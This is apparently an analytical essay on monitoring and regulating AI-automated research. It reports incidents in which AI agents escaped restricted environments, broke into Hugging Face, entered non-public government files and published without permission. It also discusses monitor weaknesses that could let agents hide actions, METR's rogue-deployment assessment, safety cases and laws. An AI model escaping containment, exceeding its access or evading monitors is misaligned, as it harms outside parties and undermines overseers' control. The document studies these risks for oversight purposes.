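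Checking the finished model is a poor way to find inherited faults. Release tests cover a limited set of situations, and the tests OpenAI already had missed the behaviour of its paused model. Faults are also easier to act on when they are found early, because abandoning a model is much harder once a company has finished it and promised it to customers. After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to train the paused model any further, even though the training signal had "already correctly penalised this behaviour", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

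Chan and colleagues add that people who take less part in AI research will lose the opportunity and expertise to find such problems. Monitoring only helps if somebody still has the expertise to understand the results.

### Findings that are dangerous before any product exists

Release tests are meant to show whether customers could use a model to do harm. But a discovery can be hazardous even if no customer uses the model that made it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise turned up a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in a lot of web software, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI told Brotli's developers, who released a corrected version. If the finding had leaked before then, it would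 have been dangerous even if OpenAI never released the agents.

Findings can spread quickly. OpenAI's paused model published, without permission, a better schedule for adjusting how fast NanoGPT learns during training. OpenAI soon took the post down, but reports that six later record-setting entries in the public NanoGPT contest cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. An unreleased model's discovery had thus helped a competitor's model do AI research. This discovery was harmless, but a software flaw could have spread in the same way.

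The evidence is thinner in biology. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial testing whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Of the novices who had help from a model, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who didn't. The trial gives no sign that the models made novices more dangerous, but so few people succeeded in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

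More importantly, the trial tested AI as an assistant to beginners, so its results don't show whether an agent working for an expert, or directing its own experiments, would come up with something hazardous. People still do most of the bench work in biology, so for now a dangerous idea usually needs a person to carry it out. An agent can find and confirm a software flaw by itself, which makes the case for monitoring currently stronger in computer security than in biology. Automated laboratories will narrow that difference.

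### Where an acceleration would first be visible

If AI began to speed up its own development, the company doing the research would see it first. Outsiders mostly judge progress by released models, which become less informative as progress gets faster. Suppose the public sees each model three months after staff start using it. If research became ten times as fast, that delay would hide as much progress as 30 months of research produces today.

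Competition limits this problem by giving companies a reason to release their models quickly. But a company whose best model is speeding up its own research also has a reason not to release it. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside noticing.

Unlike the others, this argument supports monitoring through regular figures from the company on how much of the research an agent does and how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. If someone could check those figures, nobody would need to read the agent's logs to track either one.

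### Cost and delay

Monitoring uses computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* cites OpenAI's estimate that continuous monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the work it covers, and describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster. That is slightly too high. Even if monitoring covered everything, it would use 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, of the total. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a company would make up for a 20% increase in

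365 × ln(1.2) / ln(3) ≈ 61 days

So the company loses roughly two months of progress once, plus whatever it loses by running fewer experiments in the meantime. That's a lot for a company in a close race, but small compared with the disagreements over how fast AI will advance.

False alarms also waste time. OpenAI deliberately made the first safeguards for its paused model cautious, and has since been adjusting them to interrupt staff less often.

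Pauses are a more visible drawback. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training after the July breach. After the September incident, it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, ending a break that The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts at 11 days. President Trump objects to any slowdown. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the US won't be "putting on brakes" while it leads China. Delay also postpones benefits such as new medical treatments.

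One reply is that the incidents caused the pauses, and earlier detection might have made them shorter or unnecessary. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but didn't run them on the July tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. I also think it would be wrong to promise that monitoring won't slow anything down. If it works, it will reveal problems that justify stopping, and OpenAI itself expects to pause again.

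### Secrets, scientists and narrow tools

An outsider who reads a company's research logs will learn how its next model works. Companies have good reason to protect that information, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on these grounds. But regulators could still learn a great deal from facts that reveal little about training methods, such as when an incident began, what the agents could access and how long detection took. Other information, such as how a company divides its compute between experiments and final training runs, is useful to regulators but also valuable to competitors, so companies would have to share it in confidence.

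Secrecy also harms people outside the company. In June an OpenAI agent looking up spending on medicines got into non-public files on an Australian government portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. Monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but only a duty to report, or a faster decision to report, would have shortened the second.

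Monitoring AI agents can also mean monitoring the scientists who use them, because an agent's logs contain their instructions, half-formed ideas and mistakes. Scientists who think a manager or an official will read the logs may stop trying risky ideas or avoid the monitored tools. Mario Rodríguez Mestre's suspicions about Claude and his unpublished enzymes show how easily trust can be damaged, even when a company denies any misuse.

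A company can reduce this risk by having a program look for specific actions, such as an attempt to leave a restricted environment, and letting people read a log only after an alert. Some risk remains because anyone who reads a flagged log still sees the scientist's work. Governments could also abuse the information or the powers that come with it. Chan and colleagues give the example of badly designed rules that let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

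Many research tools don't need this sort of monitoring. AlphaFold can only predict protein shapes, and AlphaEvolve's tiling rules could make Google's code slow but not wrong. Monitoring every such system would take money and expert time and add very little safety.

The incidents suggest that agents working on harmless subjects should be monitored too. The September agent was looking for a blogger and the Australian one for figures on medicines, both harmless tasks. The trouble came from capable, persistent models that could run code or reach other systems, so a tool's abilities and access are a better guide to its risk than the subject it works on. The main exception is a narrow tool whose output is itself dangerous, such as a program that designs toxins. For such a tool, controlling who can use it is probably more effective than monitoring it as it runs.

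### If the loop is still weak

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, which weakens one of the arguments for monitoring. If an explosion is far off, there is less need to detect its beginning. The other arguments don't depend on whether AI progress feeds itself. Agents broke into Hugging Face when, by that estimate, progress was not yet self-sustaining, and a leaked software flaw would be just as harmful if AI progress stopped.

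Even the argument about acceleration still holds in a weaker form. The estimate of the feedback loop's strength is very uncertain because companies publish so little of the necessary data, some of which is easy to collect. A weak loop is a good reason not to impose burdensome controls on the pace of research yet, but the loop should still be measured.

Companies should monitor research as well as build better barriers, even if these incidents were ordinary security failures. Monitoring helps engineers find which barriers have failed. OpenAI repaired its systems in early July without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the agents were online again within days. Monitoring can fail too. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that, according to The Straits Times, could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting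 its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

### Which research the arguments cover

The arguments support close monitoring of a fairly small share of research, most of it inside companies that build leading AI models.

| Research activity | Main reason to monitor it | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing leading models | Agents may escape their limits, and training may reinforce faults | Strong, with incidents at both stages |
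| Internal agents that can change training code, data or compute | Faults may affect successors | Strong for access; mostly theoretical for sabotage |
| Agents that look for software flaws | Findings are hazardous at once | Strong |
| The overall pace of a company's AI research | Acceleration would appear there first | Good for collecting figures; weak for costly controls |
| Agents that direct biology experiments | Findings could be hazardous | Depends on the subject and on how much people still do |
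| University research with released models and ordinary permissions | Faults in the model or misuse | Weak, since monitoring at release covers much of it |
| Narrow prediction and optimisation tools | Usually none | Weak |

OpenAI now accepts much of this for its own work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

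The boundary for the strictest rules will be hard to keep in place. Chan and colleagues suggest applying them to companies whose systems either lead in AI research or exceed some fixed level of ability. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, training a model to a fixed level takes a ninth of the compute after two years, so a fixed threshold would soon cover many more companies and perhaps some universities. A rule for only the leaders would continue to cover few companies, but it would end close monitoring of agents as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

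## How research activity is monitored and regulated

Without an AI company's help, outsiders can count its researchers from online profiles, estimate its computing power and test the models it releases. For almost everything else about its research, they depend on what the company measures and is willing to share.

### Fourteen indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 things to track. Some concern how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is improving. Others concern oversight, which means understanding the research and having informed control over it. The key quantity is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap, because agents produce more work to check and people who no longer write code may lose the skill to check it. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave far more detailed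 records of their work than people do.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether agents could do the work | Benchmarks leave out much of real research |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Expensive, and the answer depends on who takes part |
| Planted sabotage attempts | How often the company's safeguards catch them | Doesn't show whether AI would try this unprompted |
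| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight a model needs | A model may recognise the test and behave differently |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | The pace of progress | Doesn't show what caused the progress |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers find AI useful | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's role in major decisions | Its influence on training runs, budgets and releases | Staff may understate it |
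| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to checking agents | Tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Defects in agents' work | How well review works | People disagree about what counts as a defect |
| Attempts to subvert research | Whether agents act against their developers | Undetected attempts don't appear |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people can do the same work | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
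| Division of compute between uses | A shift towards running agents | Companies need a reliable way to classify each use |
| Compute's share of research spending | A shift from people to machines | Wages and chip prices also affect it |
| List of actions agents may take without approval | How much autonomy the company allows | Doesn't show how often agents use it |

Several of these indicators can mislead on their own. For example, a company may keep hiring researchers until AI can do nearly everything, because agents make each researcher more valuable in the meantime. A falling headcount would therefore be a late sign of automation.

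Defect rates are also easy to misread. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a company's code. Of the 200 risky changes, 10% contain a defect, compared with 1% of the 800 routine ones. People review only the risky changes and catch half of the defects in them. After review, 5% of the reviewed changes have a defect, compared with 1% of the unreviewed ones, so review appears to make code worse. The company would have to compare changes of similar risk to see that review helps.

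Counts of subversion attempts are more useful when a company also plants test attempts and measures how many its safeguards catch. If the company finds 12 real attempts in a year and its safeguards catch 60% of the planted ones, the true number is probably around 20. It could be higher, because real attempts may be harder to spot than ones a tester thought of.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also recommends comparing how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up other AI research. Safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, and a model that hides its misbehaviour can look safe. If agents doubled the output of the teams that train models but barely helped the safety teams, safeguards would improve but still fall behind the models.

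### What a research budget reveals

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data for a narrower purpose, to estimate whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. The data include the compute used to train models released since 2024 and the split of research spending between staff, experiments and research agents.

The split matters because total research effort isn't a simple count of people or chips. A company that spends its money sensibly will put more into an input that contributes more to the research, so Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. Suppose staff double in a year, experimental compute triples and compute for agents grows tenfold. If their shares of spending are 30%, 60% and 10%, research effort grows by a factor of

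2^0.3 × 3^0.6 × 10^0.1 ≈ 3.0

With shares of 20%, 50% and 30%, the factor is 4.0. If algorithmic efficiency triples in the same year, the return to research is 1.0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

Higher spending on agents lowers this part of the estimate but raises another, because a company that relies more on agents gains more when they improve. Using the earlier estimate that one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth 15% to 30% more inference compute, and taking 20%, the strength of the loop comes to

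- 1.0 × (0.1 × 0.2) × 6.5 = 0.13 in the first case
- 0.8 × (0.3 × 0.2) × 6.5 ≈ 0.31 in the second

Both loops are well below the threshold of 1, but the second is more than twice as strong. The only difference is how the company divides its budget, which no company publishes.

Outside estimates of some other inputs put annual growth at two- to threefold for staff at leading companies and about 3.3-fold for AI chips. A company could also publish its total research spending, but someone would have to adjust the figure for changing prices. No standard price index would work, because the cost of compute falls quickly while the cost of employing researchers does not.

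### Turning a measurement into a limit

Companies can publish some of these figures without much harm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates staff surveys as low in sensitivity but AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive, because it reveals how a company sets its strategy. The paper suggests that governments should collect the sensitive figures in confidence, possibly publishing only industry totals. Totals would offer limited protection because there are so few leading companies. If only two reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

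A bigger difficulty is deciding how to act on the numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported figures on productivity and agent use, but neither has proposed a value at which these figures would trigger limits. For example, a rise in Anthropic's automation index from 26% to 60% would not by itself require the company to slow down.

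Companies have set limits based on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, comes closest to a limit on the pace of research. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it makes possible a generation's worth of progress in models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. At that level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The second test would be met late, because if "several months" means four, OpenAI would first make 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace.

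### What companies monitor now

OpenAI has described its own monitoring in unusual detail. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers (small programs that sort activity into categories) inspect a model's internal activity for each fragment of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

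OpenAI met only the first of these targets in the September incident. After the alert, the training run continued for five times as long as the second target allows.

By November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its frontier models that involved tools. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal use by staff, and release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet know how the model will behave, so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access. Staff need a model with wider access for practical work, so during internal use the company depends more on the model behaving well.

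The usual safeguard for code is to review each change before it takes effect. The effectiveness of this review is harder to assess when one AI model writes the change and another reviews it, as now happens at Anthropic. A record of who wrote and reviewed each part would let a company trace a later fault to its source. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has proposed a standard for labelling AI-written code, which could help with this.

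### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries in which failures can kill people. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for applying it to AI training and said it aspired to safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced safety cases into its own process.

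A safety case for one training run might rest on the claim that the agents can't harm anyone outside the company. The argument could be that the agents have no route to the internet, that monitoring would quickly detect one that got out, and that an alert would stop the run. Each step needs its own evidence, such as tests in which other agents try to escape. The incident on 20 September contradicts two of the three steps, because an agent did get online and the run didn't stop automatically.

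The safeguards also have to fail independently. If the barriers fail once in 100 attempts and monitoring misses one escape in 100, an escape goes undetected once in 10,000 attempts, but only if the two failures don't share a cause. In July, OpenAI's barriers failed during tests it was running without the monitors that read models' reasoning, so monitoring added no protection.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the proposed process. Before a frontier run of reinforcement learning starts or continues, the training team writes the case for going ahead. Another staff member then looks for weaknesses in that case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond. The senior reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.

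Other rules apply once training is under way. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. If someone discovers a problem that invalidates the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should begin pausing every run that depends on that case. Staff should keep records that nobody can alter, and the company should publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

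The dissenting report is probably the most useful part, because people who want a run to go ahead are poor judges of their own argument. But the reviewers all work for the company and share its interest in finishing the model. The guidelines give auditors enough access to check the evidence. This helps only if the auditors are independent and can make their disagreement known.

It is also harder to make a safety case for a training run than for a finished aircraft, because the model changes as it learns and evidence from the start of a run may no longer apply near the end. Requiring a case before a run starts and again before it continues partly solves this, but someone still has to decide how much change calls for a new case.

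### METR's inspection of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes the broadest outside inspection so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR studied each company's internal use of AI as a whole, so the inspection didn't depend on a product launch.

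METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It looked at what harm agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The Hugging Face breach in July fits the assessment fairly well. Agents acted for days without OpenAI's knowledge, but OpenAI began stopping the tests the day it understood what was happening.

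The companies kept a lot of control over the process. They couldn't veto the public report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these removals only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw unannounced, so readers of the report wouldn't know if a fifth company had taken part and left after seeing unfavourable results.

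METR says on its page *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have provided access and free use of models. It is still under pressure because it needs companies to invite it back. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These limits are a reason not to rely on the report to judge which company is safest, though it is still a good account of the risks they share.

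Outside review can lead a company to change its argument. METR reviewed Anthropic's original report, which claimed that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was "very low", and then reviewed a revised version. METR published both reviews, so readers can see what it thought of the original.

### Evaluators inside the company

A one-month inspection can easily miss important events. METR's inspection period ended on 16 March, before the first unauthorised message connected to the July breach appeared on 12 May. An evaluator who worked inside the company all year would have had a chance to see it.

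In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The United States similarly stations government inspectors at nuclear power plants. The main difference is that those inspectors have legal authority, whereas a company can change the terms of a voluntary arrangement.

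Embedding an evaluator in a lab doesn't guarantee that problems will be recognised. OpenAI's own staff saw some of the agents' messages in May and didn't realise how serious they were. An embedded evaluator would need access to the logs, the expertise to understand them and a way to report concerns that doesn't go through the team running the experiment. Oversight can also be weakened at publication, as it was when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's later assessment.

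Common standards would make such inspections easier to compare. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). Standards that the companies write for themselves may favor their own interests too much, but even a shared definition of an incident would be an improvement.

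### Checks on laboratory work

Biological research can also be monitored through suppliers, because laboratories usually buy materials and services from other companies. A researcher who needs a gene typically orders the DNA from a specialist supplier. Before making it, many suppliers compare the order with sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the material. A specialist reviews any matches, because legitimate researchers, such as those developing vaccines, also order these sequences.

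In 2024, the US government set out to require recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised version of the requirement. Such a rule doesn't cover laboratories funded entirely by private money.

Automated laboratories that run experiments for outside customers can similarly check the customer, the materials and the plan. When an agent places the order, the laboratory has to identify the person or institution responsible for it, because an agent has no professional record to check. In the Chalmers yeast project, people reviewed every experimental plan for safety, which would be impossible for the 36,000 mixtures that GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots tested. A laboratory working at that scale can instead approve a list of ingredients with a permitted range for each, and have software reject any design outside those limits.

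These checks reveal less about the research than an agent's logs would, but they apply at the point where a design could become a physical hazard. They also cover orders from people who don't use AI.

### What the law requires

AI laws mostly began as rules for products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far these laws also cover systems that a company uses only internally. The table adds the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House and shows the situation as of December 2026.

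| Rule | What it requires about internal use | Who receives the information | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Assess catastrophic risks from internal use, summarise the assessments every quarter, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | State officials; the summaries are confidential | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same, with registration of developers and a 72-hour deadline for incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
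| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2025 |
| White House accord | Have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legally enforceable duty to report | Signed in September 2026 |

Both state laws apply to large developers of frontier models and shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law also protects employees who work on these risks and report concerns. New York's law has no such protection, but it requires developers to register, so officials will know which companies to ask. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

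Kwon and Casper find that it is often unclear when the duties begin. Under both state laws, a developer must review its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". A hundred researchers might use a model every day, or one team might let it run for a month with access to training code. Either could qualify as extensive use, depending on whether it is measured by the number of users, the hours of use or the model's level of access.

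The EU rules probably cover internal use, because a company can put an AI system into service for its own purposes. They exempt systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify for this exemption, but acknowledge that key boundaries are untested.

OpenAI's policy for complying with the California and EU rules, announced in *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), shows how much room this leaves. OpenAI applies the policy's risk procedures to released models and "in some cases internally", for risks from models getting around oversight. The monitoring that OpenAI described in November goes considerably further. The difference matters even while that monitoring is good, because it is voluntary and OpenAI could drop it more easily than a legal duty.

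Another gap is that internal models can change gradually, gaining new training, tools and permissions without ever having a launch date. Suppose a company requires a new assessment when a single update raises a model's ability by at least 10%. Ten updates of 5% each would raise it by 63% without triggering one. The EU code partly addresses this by naming extra tools and inference compute as reasons to update an assessment, but the company still decides when a change is important enough. California and New York require a quarterly summary, so officials should eventually learn about the change.

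Officials also have few ways to check what a company tells them. Both state laws require summaries instead of the underlying test results. In the EU, a developer must provide a detailed report when it puts a model on the market, but Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's procedures for models used only internally.

More legal power wouldn't necessarily solve this. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights. But the department would first have to know that the model existed, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying doesn't cover use inside the company. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because regulators need information to show that they are entitled to it.

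California and New York both set reporting deadlines shorter than the 30 days OpenAI took to tell the Australian government about its agent's intrusion, but these deadlines apply only to incidents that count as critical. The reports also go to state officials, who would have had to pass the warning on to Australia.

The White House accord is harder to assess. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed it as a form of self-policing. An outside auditor could look at the internal research that the laws cover poorly, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

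### Proposals for stronger rules

Chan and colleagues want governments to act before AI progress accelerates, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow afterwards. The 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which would be affected by the closer inspection they call for. Their support is some evidence that the inspection is practical, though large companies can also bear the cost of regulation more easily than smaller rivals.

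Their first priority is better information. Companies would report standard figures on how much research AI does and how fast it is improving. They would also report incidents and their procedures for giving research agents wider access. Governments could also require an independent evaluation before a company starts using a new system internally, or place evaluators inside some companies permanently. Bank regulators, for example, supervise banks continuously instead of waiting for one to fail.

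A second group of proposals would let governments limit the pace of automated research. One would cap how much capabilities may increase in a given period. If frontier models normally gain about 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or four per quarter, a cap of eight points per quarter would affect only a company improving at twice the usual speed. The cap would be difficult to apply, because the index jumps when new models appear and a company could have one unusually good quarter. One country might also be unable to sustain a slower pace if its rivals didn't follow, so Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify international agreements.

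More targeted measures could take effect faster. Governments, data centre operators and AI companies could prepare to pause specific research workloads in an emergency without shutting down a whole data centre. Governments could also require companies to run some tests on networks with no outside connection. This would slow some experiments, but it would have directly addressed the weakness behind the Hugging Face breach.

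The remaining proposals would prepare countries for sudden progress in AI. Countries could share information about incidents and run exercises that simulate an intelligence explosion, which might reveal who lacks the authority or information to respond. They could also write emergency plans for large job losses or a loss of control over AI, and fund medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks. These defences take years to develop, so waiting for clear evidence that AI progress is accelerating would leave too little time. They would also help against natural epidemics.
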